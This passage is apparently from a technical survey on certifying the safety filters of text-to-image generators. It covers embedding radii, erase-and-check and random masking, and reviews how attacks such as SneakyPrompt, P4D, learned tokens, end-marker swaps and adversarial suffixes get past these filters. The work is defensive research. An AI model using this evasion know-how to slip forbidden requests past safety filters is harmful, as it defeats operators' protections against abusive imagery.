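Suppose an image embedding has length 17, a cosine of 0.28 with the unacceptable phrase and a cosine of 0.20 with the acceptable one, and the two phrases have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The exact radius is 17 × 0.08 / √0.4, or about 2.1. The theorem gives 0.17, about a thirteenth as much. These cosines are invented, but the gap of 0.08 is realistic. On images from its strongest attack, the paper reports average gaps of 2.7 to 16.8 after fine-tuning, depending on the concept. Two cosines cannot differ by more than 2, so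 these figures presumably include the factor of 100 and correspond to gaps of about 0.03 to 0.17.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with the same length and the same similarity between the phrases.

| Gap between the cosines | Filter's confidence | Radius from the theorem | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.08 | 99.97% | 0.17 | 2.15 |
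| 0.17 | over 99.99% | 0.17 | 4.57 |

The theorem's bound is loose for two reasons. Step 3 adds the two rates as if an attacker could lower one similarity and raise the other with a single move, each at its maximum rate. When the phrases are similar, a move that lowers one similarity mostly lowers the other too, so this step makes the bound loose by a factor of about three in every row. The rest of the looseness comes from step 1, which assumes that the confidence always changes at its maximum rate. At 99.97% the confidence curve is nearly flat, so the embedding has to move a long way before the confidence drops noticeably.

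The exact radius depends on how similar the phrases' embeddings are. If fine-tuning made them perpendicular, the image with a gap of 0.08 would have a radius of 0.96 instead of 2.15. That is still almost six times the radius the theorem gives.

For thresholds other than 0.5, the boundary is a cone instead of a plane. The distance from x to the boundary is ‖x‖ sin(θ₀ − θ), where θ is the angle between x and u − a, and θ₀ is the angle at which the filter stops flagging. This formula holds as long as θ₀ − θ is at most 90 degrees. An operator could use this exact radius instead of the theorem at any threshold, without retraining the filter.

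The distance of 7 between acceptable and unacceptable images is a poor standard for judging the bound, because the boundary lies somewhere between the two images. If the boundary is flat and two images on opposite sides are exactly 7 apart, their distances to it add up to at most 7, and possibly much less. An exact radius of about 2 would be consistent with that separation.

### Applying the methods to prompts

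These calculations do not depend on where the embedding came from. A prompt filter could compare the prompt's embedding with those of "nudity" and "clean" and use the exact formula above. Espresso's numbers would not apply, because text embeddings differ from image embeddings in their lengths and similarities. An operator could also compute a Lipschitz bound for SafeGuider's three-layer classifier or smooth the end-marker vector. Seferis and colleagues note that Gaussian noise can be added to text embeddings, although their experiments change only the image.

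*InGuard* blocks a prompt when the prompt's grade for pornography or gore reaches a threshold set for each generator. A certificate would only need to guarantee that the decision to block doesn't change, so requiring the exact grade to stay the same would be needlessly strict. With smoothing, the operator can count a vote for any grade at or above the threshold as a vote to block.

The classifier takes the average of the token vectors as input, and a certified radius for the average differs from the radius for the full set of vectors. If the full set moves by a total distance of d, the average of n vectors moves by at most d/√n. For a prompt of 64 tokens, a radius of 0.5 on the average is therefore equivalent to a radius of 4 on the full set. Dividing each radius by the typical norm of the certified vector makes radii easier to compare.

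No published work appears to have computed any of these certificates for an image generator's prompt filter. In the closest work, *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) certified filters that protect language models from harmful prompts. They trained three such filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each ends in a linear score and a sigmoid, so the flat-boundary argument applies to the vector that represents the whole prompt.

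Instead of a ball around one prompt, they certify a region meant to contain harmful prompts in general, which is closer to what a provider wants. They take the vectors of 10,000 known toxic texts, rotate the axes to fit the data, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. If coordinate i of the box runs from l_i to u_i, the lowest score anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

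If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates.

Every box failed for all three filters, including smaller boxes drawn around clusters of similar texts. These failures are less informative about attacks than they look, because a box that contains a misclassified text cannot pass. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes had confidence scores between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold tested. The boxes also covered harmful text poorly. For the Llama filter, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

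Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and computed the share of each distribution that the filter would flag. At the normal thresholds, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but its precision and recall at that threshold imply that it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts. These shares are the probability that the filter flags a vector drawn at random from the fitted distribution. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so a 90% share does not mean that the filter stops 90% of attacks.

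The proof covers only the final linear layer and the sigmoid. Kezins and colleagues found vectors where the filter fails but could not convert them back into prompts, so it remains unknown whether any prompt could produce them.

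## Why an embedding radius does not cover rewritten prompts

The doubt that Kezins and colleagues ran into applies to every certificate measured in embedding space, because most users submit words, while the proofs concern distances between vectors.

Researchers who verify language classifiers call this mismatch the embedding gap. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term in two senses in *NLP Verification*. The mathematical sense is that most vectors in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, so a proof about a region of the space mostly covers points that no text can produce. The linguistic sense is that distances between vectors do not reliably reflect differences in meaning, and the encoder may put two sentences with different meanings close together.

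A certified radius becomes a guarantee about wording only if the operator also knows how far the embedding moves when the words change.

### How few prompts a small ball contains

In image classification, every point near a photograph is also an image that an attacker could submit. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, however, accepts a finite number of prompts, about 10³⁵² with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 75 between the start and end markers. Each prompt's embedding is therefore an isolated point, and the points immediately around it don't correspond to any prompt.

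Even this many points leave the space almost empty. The end-marker vector has 768 numbers, and in 768 dimensions a ball with 1% of another's radius has 10⁻¹⁵³⁶ of its volume. If prompts were spread evenly through a ball-shaped region, neighbours would be roughly a third of the region's radius apart. Real embeddings cluster, so similar prompts are probably much closer than that. Some variants share a vector. Casadio and colleagues left capitalisation changes out of their tests because these did not alter the sentence's embedding.

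In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took the embeddings of 100 image captions and had a program search for any string of tokens with nearly the same embedding. For the CLIP encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the strings reached an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target and contained about a third of the caption's words. Two vectors of equal length with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart, so 0.89 corresponds to a distance of about 47% of the length. For two larger encoders, the distances were about 53% and 35%.

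The search was not exhaustive, and closer strings certainly exist, since the caption itself is at distance zero. But even a program that searched directly for strings that match the embedding usually stopped far outside a radius of a few percent. The table gives the similarity a reworded prompt needs to fall inside a certified radius, assuming both vectors have the same length.

| Certified radius, as a share of the vector's length | Cosine similarity needed |
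|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99995 |
| 5% | 0.9988 |
| 10% | 0.995 |
| 30% | 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.875 |

### How far one edit can move the embedding

Changing one letter turns "a man in a coat" into "a man in a boat". The two prompts should produce different pictures, and the generator receives each prompt only as an embedding, so a useful encoder has to place their embeddings far apart.

Misspellings can have a similar effect. *Robustness in Both Domains* also searched for the two-character change that moved a caption's embedding furthest, excluding changes that created new English words. It then generated images with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. For two of the five captions it illustrates, the new picture had nothing in common with the original.

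In another test, the team used CLIP to find each caption's image, partly because developers use CLIP in similar ways to filter content. The search edited each caption to make its embedding resemble that of an unrelated sentence. The correct image ranked first for 49% of captions before editing, 37% after one character changed and 31% after two.

Other edits change the picture but hardly move the embedding, as in Wang and colleagues' two beach scenes, which differ by one adjective. The number of changed words is therefore a poor predictor of how far the embedding moves, and an operator has to measure that distance or prove a limit on it.

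### From a radius to a number of edits

Write E(p) for the embedding of prompt p, and d(p, p′) for the number of edits that turn p into p′. Suppose the filter has a certified radius r at E(p), and the operator can prove that

‖E(p) − E(p′)‖ ≤ L · d(p, p′) for every prompt p′.

The filter's decision then holds for every prompt within r/L edits of p, rounded down. With r = 2, the guarantee covers two edits if L = 0.8 and none if L = 5.

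The constant L is a Lipschitz constant adapted to text. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the ordinary definition assumes numerical inputs, so it does not apply directly to text. Researchers instead measure the distance between inputs with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

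#### A proven bound for a simpler network

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for convolutional text classifiers, which slide a small window along the characters of a text. Its method, LipsLev, bounds the whole classifier, so it needs no separate embedding radius. The proof tracks the effect of one edit through the network.

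1. The classifier represents each character by a vector. An edit adds a vector, removes one or swaps one for another. The resulting change is at most M(E), the larger of two numbers: the length of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between any two.
2. A convolutional layer with a window of q characters has q weight matrices, and each character passes through each matrix once. The layer can therefore enlarge a change by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of its q matrices. The activation function adds no further stretching.
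3. The classifier adds up the last layer's outputs over all positions and scores each class with a weight vector. The margin between classes y and z changes by at most ‖w_y − w_z‖ times the change in that sum.

Multiplying these factors gives

change in margin ≤ ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E) · (number of edits).

An insertion makes the text longer, so the proof must also compare sequences of different lengths. It uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total distance over all alignments of two sequences, where each unmatched vector adds its norm to the total.

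During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, so one edit can reduce the margin by at most 1. A text with a margin of 2.4 keeps its class under any two edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified correct answers for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Certification takes one pass through the network and is at least ten thousand times faster than earlier methods.

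#### Why the bound does not carry over to CLIP

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, and the LipsLev proof does not cover the attention layers that mix information from different positions. CLIP also reads tokens instead of characters, so one misspelling can split a word into several tokens and shift the position of every later token. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher expect their approach to extend to more complex models, but nobody appears to have published a useful bound for CLIP.

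A finite L must exist because the number of prompts is finite, but it can't be small. It has to cover the edits that change a prompt's embedding most, such as "coat" to "boat", and an encoder that barely reacted to such edits would be of little use to an image generator. A bound for one forbidden prompt and a restricted list of edits is more likely to be small enough to help.

Another approach, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the vectors of all permitted variants and computes the range of outputs the classifier can give for points in that box. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why this fails for unrestricted replacements. If any character can be replaced with any other, the box for even one replacement contains every text of the same length, and no useful classifier gives them all the same answer. Earlier work avoided the problem by allowing only replacements from short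 lists of synonyms.

#### Checking every edit

For very small changes, an operator can test every variant instead of relying on a bound. A 60-character prompt written with 95 possible characters has about 11,400 variants that differ by one edit, few enough to test for a short list of forbidden prompts. Two edits give roughly 65 million. Allowing every Unicode character would raise even the one-edit count to many millions, so the operator would first have to reject unusual characters or convert them to ordinary ones.

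The embedding radius adds nothing to this check. Once the encoder has processed a variant, running the small classifier on its embedding takes almost no extra compute and gives the filter's actual decision. The filter may still block a variant outside the radius. If the filter blocks all 11,400 variants, the operator has an exact certificate for one-character edits to that prompt.

### Training the encoder to resist edits

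*Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder to react less to character changes. For each training caption, LEAF tries inserting a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and again keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. LEAF trains the encoder to embed this edited caption close to where the original encoder embeds the unedited one. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one in an image generator without retraining the rest of the generator.

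The table compares models with and without LEAF training. The model in the LEAF column also had an image encoder trained to resist attacks. In the two AG-News rows, the comparison model had one too.

| Test | Without LEAF | With LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News topics, unedited text | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| AG-News topics, one character attacked | 44.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct image ranked first, unedited caption | 49.1% | 48.7% |
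| Correct image ranked first, one character attacked | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Correct image ranked first, two characters attacked | 30.7% | 40.2% |

SDXL's pictures also matched their captions better under attack when it used the LEAF encoders.

This is a large gain for little loss of ordinary accuracy, but it was measured in a test and is not guaranteed. Each time LEAF trains on a caption, it tries about a hundred of the thousands of possible edits, and the attack used for testing also tries only some of them. A better search might find edits that both missed, so 63.3% is an upper limit on the share of texts that withstand every one-character change. The 38.80% from LipsLev on the same collection is a lower limit on that share for a different classifier. Training reduces how far the edits it finds move the embedding, but it sets no maximum for the other edits.

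The team did not study word replacements, reasoning that they often change a sentence's meaning. But word replacements are one of the main threats to a prompt filter.

An operator could combine LEAF with the exhaustive check. Training with LEAF should increase the number of forbidden prompts for which the filter blocks every one-edit variant, and the check would prove that it blocks them. If the filter and the generator share the LEAF encoder, both process a misspelled forbidden prompt more like the correctly spelled one. The filter should then catch more of these prompts, but any that get through are probably more likely to produce the forbidden picture, so this side effect is worth testing first.

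### Whether real attackers are weaker than the certified one

Das and colleagues certify their image filter, Espresso, against an attacker who changes an image's embedding directly. They argue that real attackers are weaker because they control only the prompt, so Espresso should be more robust in practice than its certificate indicates.

The certificate covers only changes that move a prompt's embedding by less than 0.15. Rewriting a prompt can move its embedding farther than that, so the certificate does not cover all rewritten prompts. It would if it held for movements of any size. A proof against rewritten prompts would not cover every embedding edit either, because typed prompts can produce only some of the embeddings within the radius.

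Two image embeddings of average length that are 0.15 apart have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. A reworded prompt produces a new picture, whose embedding is unlikely to be that similar to the original's. Even the exact radius of about 2.1 in the earlier worked example would require a similarity of 0.992.

SneakyPrompt's 40% success rate against Espresso shows that control over the prompt alone is enough to defeat a certified filter.

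Attackers can also choose the direction in which they move a prompt's embedding. Some search methods look for strings whose embeddings are close to that of a forbidden request, and an embedding certificate handles this behaviour best. Das and colleagues adapted two such methods, PEZ and Ring-A-Bell, to attack defences like their own filter, Espresso. The adapted searches also give a prompt a higher score for moving towards the acceptable phrase and away from the unacceptable one. Espresso held up fairly well against both, but this is an experimental result and does not follow from the radius.

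### Tests on both sides of the gap

Three teams have attacked embeddings or images directly, and their results show how much an attacker loses by having to go through text.

Qi and colleagues replaced a malicious prompt's end-marker vector with a harmless prompt's to get past SafeGuider. The encoder computes the end-marker vector from the words before it, so this combination does not correspond to any coherent text. This is a good argument that nobody can type a prompt with that exact embedding. But some other prompt might have an end-marker vector just harmless enough to pass and word vectors that still produce the forbidden picture. The team's search for such prompts succeeded at most 1.84% of the time.

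Das and colleagues tried to find prompts that evade Espresso by working backward from images. They altered the pixels of unacceptable images until the filter accepted them, then used PEZ to find prompts that matched the altered images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not produce an evading image from these prompts, and its outputs looked quite different from the altered images. Das and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt search is only approximate and denoising tends to remove the fine pixel changes that fooled the filter. They call the trial preliminary, and it is evidence only against this method. SneakyPrompt's success shows that starting from the prompt works better.

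The third case is *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence that steers the generator instead of blocking prompts. It places a learned vector in front of the prompt's embedding to push the picture away from unsafe content. A small classifier, called the gate, scores the prompt from 0 to 1, and the score sets the strength of the push. When the team altered the embedding given to the gate, the gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and the share of unsafe pictures rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. A separate attack, which disturbed the generator's noise predictions during the defence's training, raised the share to 9.13%. That attack requires access to the training process, so it does not show what a user can do with an embedding.

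Jing and colleagues did not look for prompts that reproduce the altered embeddings, but they tested 200 harmful prompts from two published attack methods. With the defence in place, these produced unsafe pictures 1.25% and 0.42% of the time. The contrast with 11.00% fits the view that text attackers are more restricted, but the evidence is weak because the same prompts produced unsafe pictures only 13.75% and 8.40% of the time without the defence, and the paper does not describe tuning them against the gate.

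Together, the tests suggest that many embeddings that evade the filter have no matching prompt. This is encouraging for operators, but it cannot support a certificate because nobody has proved which embeddings no prompt can produce.

### Who can submit an embedding

Embedding certificates suit a hosted service that lets users supply their own embedding vectors, because those users can send any point inside the certified ball. A certificate cannot stop someone who runs the whole model from removing the filter.

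One form of user-supplied vector is a learned token, an invented word whose vector the user has tuned to make the generator draw a particular thing. Das and colleagues tried CCE, an attack that uses learned tokens, on seven generators that developers had edited to remove nudity, and it restored the nudity in all of them. A reference CLIP model classified the images as nude rather than clean with an average confidence of at least 0.92. Espresso, which inspects the finished image, detected the nudity even when the team adapted the attack to it.

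The operator has to certify the filter at the point where the user's vectors enter. A learned token enters before the text encoder, and the encoder may turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. A radius measured at the encoder's output covers the token only if the output stays within that radius.

Users who submit complete embeddings can also move them further than r. The certificate would still stop these users in practice if the image lost its forbidden content before the embedding left the certified ball. No published work appears to have tested this for a prompt filter. An operator could test it by moving a blocked embedding step by step past the filter's boundary and recording where the forbidden content disappears.

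### Measuring the gap

The operator of a service that accepts text can estimate how many rewordings a radius covers. The procedure below adapts the method Casadio and colleagues use for language classifiers.

1. Collect forbidden prompts that the filter correctly blocks, and compute the certified radius at each one.
2. Reword each prompt in several ways, and keep the kinds separate. Casadio and colleagues misspelled words, deleted, repeated and reordered them, and had language models rephrase whole sentences.
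3. Run each reworded prompt through the generator several times, and keep it only if it still produces a forbidden picture.
4. Embed the original and the reworded prompt, using the same vector or average that the filter reads. Count the pairs whose distance is no more than the radius at the original.
5. Embed a set of harmless prompts, including some worded much like the forbidden ones, and count how many fall inside any certified ball.

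Step 3 replaces a check on meaning with a check on the generated picture, which is the better test for an image generator. Casadio and colleagues used human raters, cosine similarity and a measure of shared word sequences to judge whether rewordings kept their meaning.

Step 5 matters because a certificate also covers prompts that the encoder wrongly places near prompts with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues worked on a chatbot that must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. When a language model rephrased one such question, it changed the meaning to whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the embeddings of both questions lie in the same certified region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for the second. A prompt filter certified to flag everything in a ball around a harmful prompt is guaranteed to flag any harmless prompt inside it.

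For each kind of rewording, the operator should report the share of pairs inside the radius, the typical distance divided by the radius, and the share of rewordings the filter blocks. If the typical distance is 20 times the radius, a slightly tighter proof will not help. A filter might block 98% of the rewordings while its radius covers none of them, in which case the test result is the only evidence for the filter.

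Larger balls don't solve the problem. Casadio and colleagues found that small balls contained few unseen sentences, and that larger ones, which contained more, failed verification more often. They improved both coverage and verification by embedding a sentence together with its rewordings, rotating the axes to fit those points and certifying the box around them. Training the classifier on the hardest points inside such boxes made more of them verifiable.

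The same could work for a prompt filter if the operator tests the boxes on rewordings that were not used to build them. Even if the boxes contained a high share of these, that result would describe only the rewordings tested, and an attacker could choose one that falls outside the boxes.

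## Certificates against added words: erase-and-check

Erase-and-check certifies a filter against attackers who keep a forbidden request intact and surround it with other text. The guarantee is measured in added tokens, which are easy to count, whereas the resulting shift in the embedding is unknown. The method needs no embedding radius and no access to the filter's internals. Aounon Kumar and colleagues designed it for language-model prompts and first posted it in 2023. It works with any filter that takes text as input, but no published work appears to have applied it to an image generator's prompt filter.

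Some filters, such as word lists, don't need erase-and-check because adding words cannot unblock a prompt they have blocked. A trained classifier scores the prompt as a whole, so added text can lower the score below the threshold. In one of the team's tests, adding twelve well-chosen tokens to the end of harmful prompts reduced a classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

### The procedure and its proof

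The operator picks a token budget d and an ordinary filter, called the base filter. When a prompt arrives, the procedure erases up to d tokens in every way the chosen mode permits. It runs the base filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

For example, an attacker might add "pastel cheerful picnic" to the end of "a corpse with a wound covered in blood", hoping the extra words make the prompt look harmless. The procedure erases one word from the end, then two, then three, which recovers the original text. If the base filter flags that text, the procedure blocks the whole prompt, whichever three words the attacker added.

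**Theorem.** If the base filter flags a prompt p, erase-and-check blocks every prompt made by adding up to d tokens to p in the permitted way.

1. Erasing exactly the added tokens gives back p, and the procedure tries every permitted erasure, so p is among the texts it checks.
2. The base filter flags p, and one flag is enough to block.

The proof relies on the rule that a single flagged text is enough to block the prompt. A majority vote over the same texts could certify at most d/2 added tokens at the end of a prompt. The guarantee covers only prompts that should stay blocked, so added words can still turn an allowed prompt into a blocked one. This suits a safety filter because attackers want to get blocked prompts allowed.

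If erase-and-check allows the prompt a user has just sent, it also guarantees that the prompt is not a flagged request with up to d tokens added. A certified radius around that prompt cannot support such a conclusion about the prompt itself.

Measuring certified detection requires no attacks. After any permitted addition, erase-and-check blocks at least the share of forbidden prompts that the base filter flags in their original form. This lower bound is the same for every d, but a larger d increases computing time and false alarms.

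### Three modes and their cost

Kumar and colleagues define three modes that differ in where the attacker may add tokens. In the table, n is the length of the prompt the filter receives, and the counts include the prompt itself.

| Mode | What the attacker may add | Texts to check | With n = 20, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | up to d tokens at the end | d + 1 | 4 |
| Insertion | one block of up to d tokens, anywhere | 1 + dn − d(d − 1)/2 | 58 |
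| Infusion | up to d tokens, scattered anywhere | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 1,351 |

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. For the infusion example, the filter checks the full prompt, 20 texts with one token missing, 190 with two missing and 1,140 with three missing. If the forbidden request itself had 20 tokens and the attacker added three, the filter would receive 23 tokens and check 2,048 texts.

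These counts do not depend on vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, an attacker has 125 trillion possible three-token endings, and four checks cover all of them.

### What the experiments found

The team tested two base filters. The first was Llama 2, a general language model from 2023, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task. The harmful prompts were 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection that includes requests for bomb-making instructions. The safe prompts were 520 questions and tasks written by ChatGPT. Prompts of both kinds averaged about 15 tokens. The team trained DistilBERT on 400 prompts of each kind, which left 120 of each for testing.

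Llama 2 flagged 92% of the harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. By the theorem, these are also the certified detection rates against 20 added tokens in all three modes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) gives the DistilBERT figure as 99%. The difference hardly matters with so few prompts, since detecting all 120 is consistent with a true rate as low as 97.5% at 95% confidence.

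In suffix mode, Llama 2 still allowed over 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT over 98% at every budget up to 30 tokens. The table gives DistilBERT's results in the two harder modes, with times measured on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Mode | Token budget | Safe prompts allowed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
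| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The insertion times level off because the safe prompts were short, and a 14-token prompt has no 20-token block to erase. Infusion times rise quickly, reaching nearly half a minute per prompt for six scattered tokens. Llama 2 was slower and made more mistakes as the number of checks grew, so the team stopped at 12 tokens for insertion and 3 for infusion.

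DistilBERT's low false alarm rate comes largely from its training data, which included shortened versions of the safe prompts, also labelled safe. From these, the model learned to classify fragments of safe prompts as safe. The team did not add shortened harmful prompts, because a fragment of a harmful request may be harmless.

The safe prompts were also easy to recognise. A typical one asks for the basic principles of supply and demand, which looks nothing like a request for bomb-making instructions. Two later comparisons found a much larger drop in performance on ordinary requests. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, measured how well chatbots followed detailed instructions in harmless prompts. With erase-and-check in place, the open model Vicuna's score fell from 46.8% to 22.9% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 60.8%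 to 48.1%. They attribute the loss to false positives. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found a similar drop for the newer Qwen2.5, from 61.6% to 34.4%.

Lin and colleagues also found that erase-and-check had some of the lowest attack success rates of the defences they compared. Against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies, it cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 56% to 8%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several persuasion strategies, it cut the rate only from 64% to 40%. These results are empirical, because both attacks rewrite the request and the certificate does not apply to them.

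### Faster versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also propose three shortcuts, none of which has a certificate. They tested the shortcuts with DistilBERT on harmful prompts followed by up to 20 tokens that a search program had chosen to fool that classifier.

- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened texts. With 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each.
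- GreedyEC repeatedly erases whichever token's removal raises the harmfulness score most. Nine rounds caught over 94%, with fewer than 4% of safe prompts misclassified.
- GradEC uses the classifier's gradients to search for tokens to erase. It caught 76% after 100 steps.

With a 30% sample, RandEC checks the original request only about 30% of the time, so most of its detections must have come from texts that still included some of the attacker's tokens. This attack evidently stopped working once part of the ending was missing. An attacker who knew about RandEC could search for an ending that still works when shortened, which the team did not test. The full procedure's certified detection rate does not apply to these variants.

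### Applying it to image prompts

Image prompts are mostly short. In *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of 1.8 million distinct prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion, the most common lengths are about 6 to 12 tokens. The collection's average is higher, at 30.7 tokens according to *Collaborative Generative AI* (2023), because some prompts are far longer. Stable Diffusion cuts prompts off at 75 tokens.

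The table gives the number of texts to check at three lengths: a typical short prompt, an average one and the longest possible. It leaves out erasures that would remove the whole prompt.

| Tokens received | Suffix, d = 20 | Insertion, d = 20 | Infusion, d = 3 | Infusion, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 176 | 848 |
| 31 | 21 | 431 | 4,992 | 942,649 |
| 75 | 21 | 1,311 | 70,376 | about 220 million |

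DistilBERT's times work out to about 3 milliseconds per text. At that speed, the average prompt would take 1.3 seconds in insertion mode and 15 seconds with three scattered tokens. With six, it would take about 47 minutes, which is too slow for a live service. Attackers choose how long their prompts are, so the operator has to plan for the bottom row or refuse long prompts. Refusing them would inconvenience many ordinary users, since *DiffusionDB* has a spike of prompts at the 75-token limit.

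#### What the length limit makes possible

The limit lets an operator drop the token budget in two of the three modes. A forbidden request and everything added to it must fit in the same 75 positions, so 75 checks cover an added ending of any length, and 2,850 checks cover a single inserted block of any length. Checking every unbroken run of tokens in the prompt also takes 2,850 checks and covers any amount of text added both before and after the request. These guarantees hold only if the filter cuts the prompt exactly where the generator does.

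If the base filter reads the embedding, each shortened text normally needs its own pass through the text encoder. Suffix mode can take less computation with CLIP's text encoder, where each position receives information only from earlier positions (*STEDiff*, 2026). Erasing words from the end leaves the vectors of the remaining words unchanged, so the encoder has to recompute only the end marker and the padding.

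#### Erasing whole phrases

Many image prompts consist of a main description followed by keywords, such as "the lost city of Atlantis, 4K, hyper detailed", an example from *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). An operator could treat each comma-separated phrase as a unit and check every combination of phrases. The Atlantis prompt has three phrases and therefore seven combinations to check, while a prompt with ten phrases has 1,023.

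This version covers attacks that add any number of whole phrases of any length, as long as the forbidden phrases stay intact and in order. It should cause fewer false alarms than erasing single tokens, because fragments such as "the lost city of Atlantis, 4K" are ordinary prompts. An attacker can escape the guarantee by inserting a word or comma inside a forbidden phrase. The number of phrases in a prompt needs a cap, since each extra phrase doubles the number of checks.

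#### When harmless prompts contain harmful fragments

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for image prompts than for chatbot prompts. "Blood oranges in a white bowl" is harmless, but erasing "oranges" leaves "blood in a white bowl", which the base filter should flag if the provider forbids any visible blood. Even with a budget of one scattered token, erase-and-check must then block the first prompt too, because it is the second prompt with one word added. Better training cannot remove this conflict because it follows directly from the guarantee.

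Short fragments cause similar trouble in suffix mode, where erasing the last five words of the same prompt leaves only "blood". The team's Llama 2 filter avoids this problem because it is instructed to treat very short or incomplete requests as harmless. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which can do little with a single noun, but an image generator will draw one. If an operator skipped texts of fewer than four words, "blood oranges in a white bowl" would pass in suffix mode, but the guarantee would cover only forbidden requests of four words or more.

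The team's training method needs care for the same reason. Labelling every fragment of a harmless image prompt as safe would teach the base filter to allow "blood in a white bowl", which would lower certified detection. The operator would have to generate pictures from at least the suspicious fragments and label those fragments by the results.

Even rare mistakes add up over many checks. If the base filter wrongly flagged one fragment in 10,000, independently, 1,351 checks would block about 13% of harmless prompts. The real rate would probably be lower, because a filter tends to make the same decision about similar fragments. DistilBERT's results show that training can keep false alarms rare across thousands of checks, but only on prompts that were already far from the boundary.

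### Attacks outside the guarantee

Erase-and-check only works if the base filter flags the original request, so it cannot fix a weak filter. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety filters on risky image prompts from 14 categories, including violence, drugs and copyrighted characters, and found that no filter caught a broad range of these prompts. If a base filter misses every request for a copyrighted character, the certified detection rate for that category is zero. An operator should therefore report the rate separately for each category.

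The guarantee also requires the attacked prompt to contain the original request intact. Replacing a word deletes one word and adds another, and the procedure can undo only the addition. If an attacker changes "corpse" to "body", no erasure can restore the original request. The procedure may still block the prompt, because the base filter may flag the reworded request or the original request without "corpse", but the theorem does not guarantee either.

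Small character edits can have the same effect. Typing "cor pse" splits the token that erasure would have to leave in place. Letters typed directly onto the end of a word can merge with it into a different token. Erasing whole words instead of tokens does not help, because the original word is no longer there. Some additions are easier to handle before the check. For example, an attacker might scatter typed end markers through a prompt, but a service can strip them because ordinary users have no reason to type them.

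P4D, which inserts tokens chosen by search, is the attack on image generators that most closely fits this certificate. The certificate covers a P4D prompt if the inserted tokens stay within the budget, the rest of the request is unchanged, and the base filter flags the request without the inserted tokens. SneakyPrompt replaces words, and Ring-A-Bell can produce strings that contain no readable request, so the certificate covers neither.

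Full rewrites are the most serious gap. Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on language models against role-play stories and reworded requests, which spread their harmful meaning through the whole text. The attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end.

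## Certificates against changed words: random masking, deletion and replacement

Erase-and-check cannot undo a replaced word, so certificates for replaced words rely on a vote over many altered copies of the prompt. The operator randomly masks, deletes or replaces some words in each copy and runs the base filter on all of them. An attacker who changes a few words can influence only the copies in which the change shows, so the number of those copies limits how far the vote can move.

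Researchers have tested such certificates on ordinary text classifiers, on prompt filters for language models and on a filter for text-image pairs. None of the tests described here used prompts written for an image generator.

### Hiding words at random

Suppose a prompt has N words. Each copy of the prompt keeps k of them, chosen at random, with the rest masked. The smoothed filter blocks the prompt if the base filter flags more than half of the copies.

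1. An attacker replaces r words. A copy hides all r changes if its k kept words all come from the other N − r positions. The probability of this is ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).
2. In such a copy the original prompt and the attacked prompt look identical, so the base filter gives both the same answer.
3. The share of flagged copies can therefore differ between the two prompts by at most 1 − ρ.
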